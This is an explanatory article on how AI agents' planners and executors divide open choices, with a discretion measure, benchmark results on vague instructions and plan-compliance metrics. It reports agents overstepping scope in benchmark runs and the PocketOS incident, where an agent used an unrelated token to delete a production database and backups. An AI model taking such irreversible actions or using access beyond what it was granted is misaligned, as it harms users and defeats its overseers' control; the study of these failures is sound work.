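# Plan formats in AI agents and the choices they leave to the executor

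## Planners, executors and the choices a plan leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, takes actions as well as writing text, such as searching files, running commands, filling in web forms or changing database records. In many agents, a planner writes a plan and an executor turns it into actions. Either can be a language model or an ordinary program, and the planner can also be a person. One model may play both roles at different times.

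A plan seldom settles everything. If someone asks a colleague to clear out the old files, the colleague must decide which files count as old and whether to shred them or move them to the basement. Plans for agents leave similar gaps, so control over the result can be divided. The planner has some control through the steps it specifies, and the executor has some through the decisions that remain. The runtime, ordinary software that runs a plan step by step without making judgements, can hold the executor to a certain order of steps. Whoever sets the permissions determines what the executor's credentials and tools can do, whatever the plan contains.

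### How a language-model agent works

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic loop for agents that write and run software. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service. The harness, the program around the model, runs the proposal and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes the next step, and the loop repeats until the turn ends. A request like this, to run a named function with particular arguments, is called a tool call.

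Many agents work this way without a plan. In the plain version, which researchers call ReAct (for reasoning and acting), the model gets the task and picks one action at a time. A planner adds a document between the task and this loop. Definitions of a plan vary. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking what agents are about to do, defines a plan as a finite sequence of grounded actions, meaning actions complete enough to run. This definition suits mathematical verification, which needs something definite to check. It excludes instructions like "remove the old previews", although planners often produce them.

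A planner and its executor rarely have the same information. In PlanAhead, a web-browsing agent described in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), the planner works from the goal and a single screenshot, so it has to write its plan before seeing most of the pages on which the executor will act.

An executor can also know less than the planner. Some agents start subagents, which are further model instances that each do one part of a task. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents on the company's Claude models, a subagent starts with its own standing instructions, a prompt that the parent agent writes for it, its tool definitions and usually a file of notes about the project. It does not get the parent's conversation or the results of the parent's earlier tool calls, unless it is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far.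 Otherwise, the prompt is the only content that the parent passes down, so the documentation advises developers to include any file paths, error messages and decisions that the subagent will need. The parent receives only the subagent's final message, not its intermediate steps.

Some choices stay open because the planner lacked information or did not pass it on, but planners also leave choices open on purpose. Anthropic has published an engineer's account of a system that builds whole applications from a request of one to four sentences. The engineer told the planner to expand the request into a product specification but avoid detailed technical choices, because a mistake in those would affect all the later work. Before each stretch of work, two other models, one that wrote the code and one that tested it, agreed on what would count as done. The planner left the method open but still set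 the scope, and when the engineer removed it, the coding model built an application with fewer features. This is one developer's report on an in-house system, not a controlled comparison.

Plans also differ in whether they can change during execution. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, distinguish a predefined plan, which the agent writes in full before its first action and follows without replanning, from a sequential one, where the agent carries out a step, checks the result and revises the remaining steps if it needs to. A predefined plan cannot respond to new information. If it lists a server for deletion and a colleague starts using that server again before the agent reaches that step, the agent will still delete it. A sequential plan can be revised to spare the server, but whoever can revise it for that reason can usually revise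 it for other reasons too.

### Four formats

A planner can pass a plan to an executor in four main forms. A natural-language plan is prose or a list of steps that the executor has to interpret. A graph of tool calls specifies which functions to run and which calls need the results of others. An executable plan is a program, typically in Python or a similar language, that an interpreter runs, including any branches and loops. A subgoal embedding is a learned vector, a list of numbers that represents what the executor should achieve next. Subgoal embeddings are used mostly in robotics, where learned representations feed the models that select a robot's actions, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Physical AI*.

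Real systems mix these approaches. *RunAgent* (2026) describes an agent that takes plans in natural language but lets the plan's author mark a step for a tool, Python code or a language model. A step marked for a tool still leaves open which tool to use. If a step is unmarked, a language model first judges whether a tool would do, and if none would, a second judgement settles whether to use code or a language model. The choice can greatly affect the result. For the step "pick out the old ones", Python code would apply a date rule, and the same code would give the same answer every time, whereas a language model would judge which ones count as old.

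### An example: removing the old previews

Suppose a team runs a web shop and wants its "old" preview deployments removed. A deployment is a running copy of the site. Previews are temporary copies that developers use to check a change before it goes live, and production is the copy customers use. The shop has ten deployments, and the team has a thirty-day limit in mind.

| Deployment | Kind | Created over 30 days ago | Unused for over 30 days | Owner |
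|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1, p2 | preview | yes | yes | the team |
| p3 | preview | yes | yes | another team |
| p4, p5 | preview | yes | no | the team |
| p6, p7, p8 | preview | no | no | the team |
| p9, p10 | production | no | no | the team |

The request leaves four choices open. "Old" may refer to the creation date, which covers p1 to p5, or to the last use, which covers only p1 to p3. The executor may include p3 or leave it alone because it belongs to somebody else. It may delete the deployments permanently or archive them so that the team can restore them. It may ask before acting or proceed without asking.

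Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified if it leaves the right operation, object or scope unstated, so the agent can't be sure what to do. Their benchmark of 69 kinds of operations task includes references such as "the old one" or "the stale config" in settings where several things fit. The agents mostly guessed. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted either touched something it should have left alone or went further than the task required. The researchers had switched off confirmation for individual actions, and only one in 32 of their wordings was fully explicit, so these rates apply to agents following vague instructions with no one checking each action and don't estimate how often agents make these errors in ordinary use.

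### Counting discretion

Discretion is the range of outcomes that the executor can bring about through open choices. A simple way to make it countable is to take a plan π and the state s of the world in which the executor starts, and to write C(π, s) for the set of courses of action that satisfy the plan in that state. If the set has N members and all are equally likely, the discretion is

D = log₂ N bits,

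where one bit corresponds to a single choice between two equally likely options. In the example the four choices multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 courses, or 4 bits. This assumes that the executor decides once, for the whole batch, between deleting and archiving, and that "asking" means proposing one specific course and waiting for a yes. It also treats courses as the same when they differ in nothing that matters to the outcome. Five deletions can happen in 120 different orders, but all 120 leave the shop in the same condition and count once.

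The number depends on the state as well as the wording. If nobody had opened p4 or p5 for a month, both readings of "old" would mean p1 to p5, and the same sentence would leave 8 courses, or 3 bits. The planner can reduce the number by checking the list of deployments first. It needs that list to write "Ask the team, then archive p1 and p2", which leaves one course, or zero bits.

Treating all the permitted courses as equally likely is a simplification. The general measure is entropy, which has a maximum of log₂ N. An executor that takes one of the 16 courses 90% of the time, and splits the other 10% evenly among the rest, has an entropy of only about 0.86 bits. Such an executor is predictable, but it still makes the choice, because its habit does not come from the plan. The number of permitted courses is therefore more useful than entropy for comparing plans.

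This reference uses its own count to compare formats on a common example, and the count ignores the stakes. The choice between deleting and archiving counts as one bit, and so does the choice between announcing the clean-up by e-mail and by chat. The count leaves out what economists call the residual loss, which is the value lost because an agent decides differently from how the person who hired it would have. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents and describes a trade-off in which letting an agent do more leaves the principal less to review but allows more to go wrong.

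### Advisory and enforced plans

The discussion so far has assumed that the executor follows the plan. Often the plan is only advisory, meaning that the executor reads it but nothing forces the executor to follow it. In an enforced plan, software outside the executor imposes the steps or the limits.

Oota and colleagues built both kinds from the same models. In one condition, the model chose a way of planning and wrote a plan. An ordinary ReAct executor received the plan as part of its input text and still picked one action at a time. In the other condition, the model declared only its way of planning, and a router (a fixed rule with no model) sent the task to an executor written for that way of planning. The declaration therefore determined the control flow (the order, branching and repetition of steps).

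Whether a plan is enforced is separate from how much discretion it leaves the executor. Software can force an executor to list the deployments, select the old ones and remove them, in exactly that order, and still leave all four choices in the example open. The wording of a prose note such as "archive p1 and p2 and nothing else" leaves no discretion, but the note doesn't force the executor to comply.

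Under an advisory plan, the executor can do whatever its permissions allow. If its credentials give it access to all ten deployments, it can delete, archive or leave each one, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible end states, or nearly 16 bits. Only eight of those satisfy the request, and the rest include every way of taking down the live shop. In the PocketOS incident of 2026, as Ji and colleagues recount it, an agent working on a staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the system, reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups. Delegating work to a subagent does not by itself reduce what can go wrong. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in subagents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, although most run with fewer tools.

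### Plans as programs and plans as communication

The dispute over how much a plan should settle is older than language models. Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted two views in *What are plans for?*, an MIT memo that appeared in print in 1990. On the plan-as-program view, a plan consists of primitive actions such as PUT-ON(x, y), which a simple interpreter carries out mechanically. The interpreter makes no substitutions and returns control to the planner if it gets into trouble. In their words, "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb", where "executive" means what researchers now call the executor. On the plan-as-communication view, a plan is like directions from a friend. The person using it treats it as one resource among several and keeps deciding what to do.

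Their example is the walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. One sentence of directions was enough for three people who did not know the area, even though it leaves out a detour around a fence and one of the streets it mentions had no sign near the crossing. The directions relied on what the walkers would see along the way. For example, "left up the hill" identifies a street because only one hill is visible from that corner.

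Agre and Chapman gave four objections to treating plans as programs. Working out a complete plan is computationally intractable. The world changes while the plan runs. A dumb executor needs every detail spelled out, so the planner makes decisions in advance that the executor could make better in the actual situation. And somebody has to connect the symbols in the plan to things in the world, which is easy if every object carries a bar code and hard for cars in a parking lot. They also disliked the usual compromise, in which the executor follows the plan until something breaks and then calls the planner again, because such a system detects a problem only by running into it and never takes advantage of unexpected opportunities.

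Like "the hill", the word "old" in the deployment example is supposed to become clear once the executor sees the situation. It fails because it could refer to two things there. On this view, discretion is harmless, even useful, as long as the plan's author and its user understand the situation in the same way. Agre and Chapman's evidence for such shared understanding came from the three walkers and from videotaped players of cooperative arcade games. They did not claim to know whether the same would hold for robots, and whether a language model understands what a particular team means by "old" also needs to be tested.

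### Who decides when the agreement has no clause

Economists have studied this problem in contracts. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start by observing that a contract covering every contingency would be extremely costly to write. They divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights of control, which cover everything else, and they define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a set number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes another print run profitable. The contract has no provision for one, so the owner of the printing press decides. More generally, when nobody has specified how to make a choice, an explicit or implicit default must let one of the parties make it.

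An open choice in a plan is a missing provision of this sort. In most agents, nobody has written down who makes such choices by default, so they fall to the executor, much as they fall to the printer, because it operates the machinery. Designers can assign them elsewhere. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (2026) draws on the same theory to assign separate responsibility for specifying an agent's mandate, carrying it out and handling the cases it does not resolve.

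Not all of the theory's conclusions carry over to AI agents. Grossman and Hart wanted to explain which firms should own which assets, and their answer is based on incentives. Two managers invest before they know how things will turn out. Afterwards they can bargain at no cost over whatever the contract omitted, so the final decision is efficient whoever the owner is. But ownership affects how they split the gains, and therefore how much each is willing to invest beforehand. Hart, in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, later compared residual control rights to any other good, in that they have an optimal allocation. A language model that deletes web deployments has invested nothing in the relationship and does not bargain over its share. It can do something like renegotiation by stopping to ask, which takes the team's time and attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes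 further and holds that an artificial agent has no interests, though its decisions still diverge from what the principal wanted. Even if one doubts that agents have no interests, the divergence remains, because an executor can pick the wrong meaning of "old" without any motive.

Holding the right to decide is also different from deciding. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right formal authority and the effective control real authority. In their model a superior and a subordinate choose one project or none. The superior finds out with probability E which project is best for her, and the subordinate finds out with probability e which is best for him. If she is informed, she takes her own favourite. If she is not and he is, she approves his proposal, because she would risk something worse by overruling him blindly. He then has real authority,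 and this happens with probability (1 − E)e. Her expected payoff is

u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where B is what her best project is worth to her, α (above 0 and at most 1) is the fraction of that value she can expect from the project he prefers, and g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. Take a superior with too much on her desk, so that E is 0.1, and a subordinate who knows his business, with e at 0.9. He effectively decides in 81% of cases, although she could overrule him in every one. If α is one half, she can expect about half of B before her own costs.

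For an agent, α can stand for how well the executor's reading of a task agrees with the team's, even if the executor wants nothing for itself. The model then applies wherever one party approves what another has looked into. A parent agent that receives only its subagent's final message has formal authority over the work but little means of using it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system advising managers can acquire real authority by drawing up the options and framing the trade-offs, while the managers keep the sign-off. In the deployment example, asking before proceeding does not always safeguard the other three choices. If the executor asks "Delete p1 to p5?" and a busy developer answers yes without knowing that p3 belongs to another team, the executor has still chosen what happens to p3.

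## Plans written in natural language

A plan written as prose becomes part of the executor's context, the single stretch of text that a language model works from. The developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's task usually come before the plan, and the executor's own actions and the output of its tool calls are added after it. The model chooses each action based on all of this text. Training teaches models to give some parts more weight than others, for instance to favour the developer's instructions over a line in a log file. But nothing compares the action with the plan unless a developer adds a check.

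A plan can also lose influence as an agent's context grows. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that answers research questions with the help of subagents. It saves its plan to a separate memory before it starts, because it would lose part of its context past 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Long contexts cause trouble well before they reach the limit. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports that models make less intelligent decisions as their context grows, because they may overlook important details. *Planner Agent*, the documentation of a planning tool for Claude, therefore recommends plans of only two or three tasks, which an executor can finish within about half its context limit.

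When a plan leaves a choice open, the executor makes that choice using the rest of its context and habits from training. A weaker executor can make mistakes even when the plan seems complete. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives an example from 2024, when many coding tools had a large model describe a code change in prose and a small model rewrite the file to match. The small model often made the wrong edit because of very slight ambiguities in the description. By 2025, it was more common for a single model to decide on the change and make it in one action.

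### One sentence, sixteen courses

Suppose the planner for the web shop writes "Remove the old preview deployments and tell their owners." This instruction rules out removing the two production deployments, as well as p6, p7 and p8, which are recent by any measure. It also requires the executor to send a message. If the team makes all its announcements in one chat channel, the executor also knows where to send it.

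The sentence leaves open the same four choices as the original request. "Old" and "remove" are as ambiguous as before. "Their owners" suggests that the deployments may belong to more than one team, which makes it more likely that the planner meant to include p3, but an executor that leaves p3 alone still satisfies the sentence. "Tell" could mean asking the owners for approval beforehand or notifying them afterward. The sentence therefore allows 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 courses of action, or 4 bits. The planner can settle the choices one at a time.

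| Instruction | Courses | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the old preview deployments and tell their owners | 16 | 4 |
| Archive the old preview deployments and tell their owners | 8 | 3 |
| Archive the team's own old preview deployments and tell their owners | 4 | 2 |
| Archive the team's own preview deployments that nobody has used for thirty days, and tell their owners | 2 | 1 |
| Archive the team's own preview deployments that nobody has used for thirty days, then tell the team | 1 | 0 |

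The last instruction is only about twice as long as the original and doesn't name any deployments. A planner could write it without seeing the list if it knew which distinctions mattered, but knowing them is the harder requirement. A planner that has never come across another team's previews has no reason to write "the team's own", and nothing in its plan will show that it missed this distinction.

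### What agents do with vague instructions

Ambiguity in a plan would matter little if executors asked what the team meant. Ji and colleagues built the benchmark UnderSpecBench to measure how often agents act without asking. Each of its 69 families of tasks comes from a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. The tasks include deleting stale branches of a code repository, silencing an alert and deleting the route to a preview. For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 vaguer ones by substituting phrases, which gave 2,208 prompts. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same within a family, so differences in behaviour came from the wording.

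The wordings varied along three axes. Intent clarity had four levels, from a fully stated action to wording that removed the context and hinted at a live production system. Target certainty also had four levels, from a unique, complete name to "the old one" when several things fitted that description. Blast radius, or how far the damage from a mistake would spread, was either contained or shared. The axes correspond to the action, object and environment that a US government standard for access control requires before a system can authorise a request.

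A program scored each run without using a language model. It compared the state of the system before and after the run with a list of what the agent should change and what it should leave alone. If the right action in the web shop were to archive p1 and p2, archiving p4 would count as a wrong target, and permanently deleting p1 would count as exceeding the scope. A run was a safe success only if the agent took the intended action and made neither mistake. A run with either mistake counted as overstepping.

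The researchers tested five combinations of three models and three harnesses. The rates in the table below are based on all scored runs, except in the column for runs in which the agent acted.

| Harness | Model | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, of runs with an action | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode | Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
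| OpenCode | DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex | Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

The paper's headline range for how often agents overstepped, 55.8% to 67.8%, covers only the runs in which the agent acted, although the abstract gives it as a share of all runs. Across all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The choice of denominator also affects which agent looks best. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and had both the most safe successes and the most violations, so a benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have ranked it first.

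Target certainty mattered most. When the instruction identified a unique target, 67.9% of the runs with an action were safe successes. At the vaguest level, only 8.6% of such runs were safe successes, and in 75.1% the agent acted on a wrong target. Part of this drop follows from the design, because when an instruction fits several objects and only one counts as correct, even a sensible guess will often be wrong. The agents could have held back instead, but they still acted in about 60% of all runs at the vaguest level, compared with about 71% at the clearest.

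Vague intent did less damage, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs with an action. Ji and colleagues conclude that agents can recover from weak wording if the target is unique, but these averages don't isolate that case because they mix all levels of target certainty.

Blast radius made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to others, and their rates of safe success differed by at most one percentage point. The researchers acknowledge that this was a weaker test than the other two because it had only two levels. Still, the difference was small for all five combinations. Vague plans would be much safer if executors grew more careful as the stakes rose, but these agents showed little sign of doing so.

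The agents that did stop seldom refused outright, doing so in at most 2.5% of any combination's runs. Some asked a question, while others stopped after an analysis or a dry run. Questions became more common as the target became vaguer. As the intent became vaguer, they increased up to the third level and then declined. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent something definite to ask about ("which of these three?"), whereas a vague purpose doesn't. How often agents asked also depended heavily on the model, and to some extent on the harness. Haiku asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never did. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in Codex, made by the same company, as in OpenCode. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking an obvious option, but they did not test this.

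How often the agent exceeded the necessary scope also depended on the kind of system. The rate was 14.4% on tasks like managing issues, where the agent changes one self-contained item. It was 59.8% on deployment and traffic control tasks, where the agent edits shared components such as routing rules and can affect more than the intended item. This group includes deleting a preview route, the task closest to the web shop's clean-up.

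These rates may not apply to other agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, not their makers' strongest. The test systems also lacked the conversations and working customs that a real operator would use to tell which "old one" somebody meant. Only one action counted as correct in each task, so an agent got no credit for a defensible alternative.

### The PocketOS deletion

A stronger model does not remove the problem. Jer Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. In his April 2026 post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, he says the company's developers were using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It decided to fix this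 by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

The agent needed authorisation, so it searched the files and found an access token in one unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to manage domain names, but it also authorised deletions. The agent then sent Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the production database and the volume's own backups. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy and rebuilt recent bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails.

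Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, reports that Crane confirmed the data's recovery two days after the incident. Railway, the hosting company, gives its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which shows the same request as Crane's post. Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site and now delays deletions requested in this way by 48 hours. Crane writes that customers could not restrict what a token authorised, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious.

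Ji and colleagues treat the incident as underspecification, because the instruction did not confine the agent to staging. That explains only part of what happened, since nobody had asked for a deletion of any kind. The agent had to choose how to handle an obstacle that the task's author had not foreseen, and it could have stopped, asked or looked for the right credentials.

The agent had also received rules. When Crane asked it for an explanation, it quoted an instruction never to guess and another against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so deleting a storage volume through a hosting company's web interface is not a git command. A person would probably see that the rule applied in spirit, and the agent treated it that way afterwards. But when a prohibition gives only an example, the reader has to decide which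 similar cases it covers. The agent's reply is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever led to the action. The reply does show that the agent had these rules in its instructions, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

### Subagents with vague briefs

When several executors work in parallel from the same plan, each can make a reasonable choice and the results can still clash. Suppose two subagents independently settle the same open choices, each with two options. If they choose at random, they agree on all of n choices with probability (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/16 for the four in the web shop. Subagents that run the same model share habits, which helps. If both take the same usual option 90% of the time, they agree on any one choice with probability

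0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82,

and on all four with probability 0.82⁴, or about 0.45. So even two very predictable subagents would clash more often than not. If one subagent removes the deployments and another writes the messages, the first may include p3 while the second assumes that p3 is out of scope. Then p3 disappears and its owners hear nothing about it.

In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent could give its subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent could not correct them along the way because it waited for all of them to finish, and the subagents could not coordinate among themselves. Anthropic concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources,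 and clear boundaries for its task. Teaching slides from UT Austin similarly contrast "tell me what matters" with a request for at most five claims, each with its supporting passage, and an instruction to stop at three sources.

A day before Anthropic's account, Cognition published its case against multi-agent systems. Yan imagines an agent that has to build a copy of the game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one subagent and the bird to another. The background comes out looking like Super Mario Bros., and the bird moves nothing like the original. Giving the subagents the original request would not be enough, because by then the agent may have had a long conversation with the user and called several tools, and any detail could affect what a subtask means. Even subagents that receive the full history cannot see each other's work in progress, so the bird and the background may still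 have different visual styles. Yan writes that "actions carry implicit decisions" and recommends a single agent that does everything in sequence.

The example is hypothetical, and the two companies disagree less than it seems from the titles. Anthropic's subagents gathered information and the lead agent merged it, so the harm from duplicated or misdirected searches was mostly wasted effort. In the company's internal tests, this setup outperformed a single agent by 90.2%, although it used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat. Anthropic also considered most coding tasks a poor fit for this setup, and Yan accepted subagents that only answer questions.

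By April 2026, Yan had revised his advice. He reported that multi-agent systems worked best when a single agent made all the changes and the others contributed information and judgement. Devin could also by then split a larger task among child agents under a manager, but this took more work than Cognition expected. One problem Yan lists is that agents wrongly assume their child agents have the same information they do. An agent that assumes this would leave things out of its briefs without noticing.

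### Marking which decisions are fixed

When a plan in ordinary prose leaves out a detail, the reason for the omission is often unclear. If the plan does not specify whether to delete or archive, the planner may not care, or may never have thought about it. The executor should probably go ahead in the first case and ask in the second, but it cannot tell which case it is in. Some plan formats address this by separating fixed decisions from open ones.

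*Planner Agent* documents a workflow in which the user first discusses the work with the system, which records the outcome in a file under three headings. The planner must follow "Locked Decisions" exactly as the user stated them and leave "Deferred Ideas" out of the plan. "Claude's Discretion" covers matters on which the model should use its own judgement and write down what it decided. This discretion belongs to the planner, which should turn those matters into instructions before the plan reaches the executor, so that the executor can work "without interpretation".

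Every task has four required fields: the files it affects, the action, a way to verify the result and the criteria for being done. The documentation's example is a login function. It specifies how to check passwords, a session that expires after fifteen minutes and which code library to use, with the reason for avoiding an alternative. It leaves open whether the function should limit repeated attempts, which matters if someone tries to guess a password. A version without a limit would pass the check, which only requires that valid credentials work and invalid ones don't.

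The format also allows the planner to insert a checkpoint, where the executor pauses so that the user can make an implementation choice. The choice then stays open until execution, when more information is available, but it doesn't fall to the executor. For the web shop, a plan that separated the decisions in this way might read:

- Fixed: archive the team's own previews that are more than thirty days old. Delete nothing. Tell the team afterwards.
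- For the executor to decide: the order of the work and the wording of the message.
- Ask first: any of these previews that somebody has used in the last thirty days, and anything else this plan does not cover.

With this plan, the executor archives p1 and p2, leaves p3 alone and asks about p4 and p5. Its remaining decisions don't affect which deployments survive. The last item sets a default for unforeseen cases, which gives the team something like the residual rights that Grossman and Hart described. This default helps only if the executor recognises that a case is unforeseen, and the agents in UnderSpecBench were better at noticing a missing target than a vague purpose. The list is also still prose in the executor's context, like the rules at PocketOS, and whether executors follow clear instructions needs separate evidence.

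### The case for leaving plans open

A plan that leaves the executor no choices also causes problems, mainly because the planner writes it before knowing the state in which the executor will act. If a developer opens p2 after the planner has written "archive p1 and p2", that instruction is wrong, but "archive what nobody has used for thirty days" is still right. More detailed steps tend to fail sooner. For example, "delete the third row of the list" fails as soon as someone sorts the list differently.

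Anthropic argues that a planner can't set a fixed path for complex research because each finding affects what to look for next. Its evaluators found that agents starting from the same point could take entirely different and equally valid routes. It therefore tried to give its agents "good heuristics rather than rigid rules", but it set firm limits in places after early agents started as many as fifty subagents for a simple question. Its prompts now suggest one agent and three to ten tool calls for finding a fact, and more than ten subagents for complex research, but leave the route to the agents.

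Yan reports that at Cognition, agents managing other agents tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the manager did not know the code well. The company also let a smaller model consult a stronger one. When the smaller model's question depended on a file neither had read, the stronger model tended to make up theories. The better answer was to tell the smaller model to read the file and ask again. Likewise, a planner that lacks information can include a step for the executor to get it.

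An executor that has not seen the plan can also notice that the plan is wrong. Cognition has one agent write code and another review it, and this worked best when the two shared no context beforehand. The reviewer saw only the changes, so it could question an insecure design that the user had requested. According to Yan, the reviewer found an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. These are the company's figures for its own product, without a comparison to a reviewer that had the full context.

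Aghion and Tirole's model gives a rough way to compare the two options, with the planner as the superior and the executor as the subordinate. E and e are then the chances that planner and executor know the best course, while B and α mean what they did before. If the planner settles the choice and does nothing when it doesn't know, it can expect E·B. If it leaves the choice open, it can expect e·α·B. In their model, an uninformed subordinate also does nothing, which costs nothing. The agents in UnderSpecBench often guessed instead, so the formula needs another term for H, the damage from a wrong guess. Leaving the choice open is better if

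e·α·B − (1 − e)·H > E·B.

If the planner knows the answer half the time, and the executor sees the actual state and has e and α both at 0.9, the condition becomes 0.81B − 0.1H > 0.5B, so H must be less than 3.1 times B. A web search that may be wasted easily meets this condition, because H is only the cost of some tokens. Deleting another team's deployment to save a little on hosting does not, even though the executor is much better informed than the planner.

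If the executor asked whenever it was unsure, the cost of a question would replace H, and the condition would hold far more often. The blast radius results suggest that planners shouldn't rely on this, since the agents asked about as often when a mistake would be contained as when it would spread. The planner therefore has to account for the stakes itself. The web shop can safely tell an executor to "find out why the previews load slowly" and leave the method open, as long as the executor only reads logs and measures loading times. If the executor may also need to change something, the plan should name what it may change.

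## Whether executors follow the plans they are given

A plan that names what the executor may change protects the web shop only if the executor follows it. Suppose the executor removes p4, a preview that the team still uses, during the clean-up. If the plan read "remove the old previews", the executor made a bad choice that the plan left open, because removing p4 is in C(π, s), the set of courses that satisfy the plan. If the plan read "archive p1 and p2 and nothing else", removing p4 is outside that set, so the executor departed from the plan.

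If a deployment fails because the plan left a choice open, the team can word the plan more precisely. If it fails because the executor departed from a plan that was already precise, more precise wording won't help, and the team would need reminders, a different model or software that enforces the plan. An agent can also strictly follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem, so *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the quality of a plan separately from adherence to it.

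### Scoring a run against its plan

To measure departures from a plan, researchers need a record of what the executor did and a rule for comparing it with the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measures departures in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The tasks were bug reports from real projects, taken from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

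SWE-agent's standing instructions contain a four-phase plan. In this plan, the executor finds and reads the relevant code (navigation, N), writes a test that fails because of the bug (reproduction, R), edits the code (patch, P) and runs its tests on the result (validation, V). The plan is advisory, and it specifies only the kinds of work and their order. The executor chooses which files to read, what to test and how to fix the bug.

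A program used fixed rules to assign each action to a phase. For example, running a newly written test counted as reproduction before the first edit to the code and as validation after it. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels, and all three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly.

Let Φ be the set of m phases in the plan and L the set of phases that occur in the run. Phase compliance is the share of the planned phases that occur at all:

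PPC = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|.

Order compliance depends on where each phase first occurs. If i₁ is the step at which the plan's first phase begins in the run, i₂ the step at which its second phase begins, and so on, then

POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m,

where LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, meaning the largest number of phases that began in the planned order. Phase fidelity falls when the run contains kinds of work that the plan does not mention:

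PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3).

In one of the paper's examples, the executor wrote a reproduction test at step 1, began navigating the code at step 5, first edited it at step 8 and began validation at step 10. In the plan's order (N, R, P, V), the starting steps are 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence contains three of these four steps (for example, 1, 8 and 10), so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occurred, so phase compliance is 1. If the executor did nothing outside the plan, the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91. The run did not fix the bug.

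In another example, the executor went straight from navigation to the patch and submitted it. Phase compliance is 1/2 because the executor covered two of the four phases. Order compliance is also 1/2 because its formula divides by all four phases too. The overall score is 0.25^(1/3), or about 0.63. Omitting a phase therefore lowers two of the three components, while doing it at the wrong time lowers one.

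These scores measure what kind of work the executor did, not how well it did it, so a reproduction test that checks the wrong thing counts as much as a good one.

### Four models with the same plan

Liu and colleagues ran SWE-agent with four models, none of which was a flagship by late 2026. Each model worked on 497 bugs from SWE-bench Verified under eight settings: the standard plan, no plan, a plan without reproduction, a plan without validation, two plans with an added phase, a plan with the phases reordered, and the standard plan with regular reminders.

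| Model | With the standard plan | With no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | All phases in order, plus work outside the plan | Mostly the same order, slightly fewer bugs fixed |
| GPT-5 mini | Often skips reproduction on easier bugs, adds other work | Similar phases, slightly fewer bugs fixed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Almost nothing outside the plan, but omits or reorders phases | Mostly navigation, then patch; substantially fewer fixed |
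| DeepSeek-R1 | Lowest compliance of the four | Mostly navigation, then patch; the largest drop |

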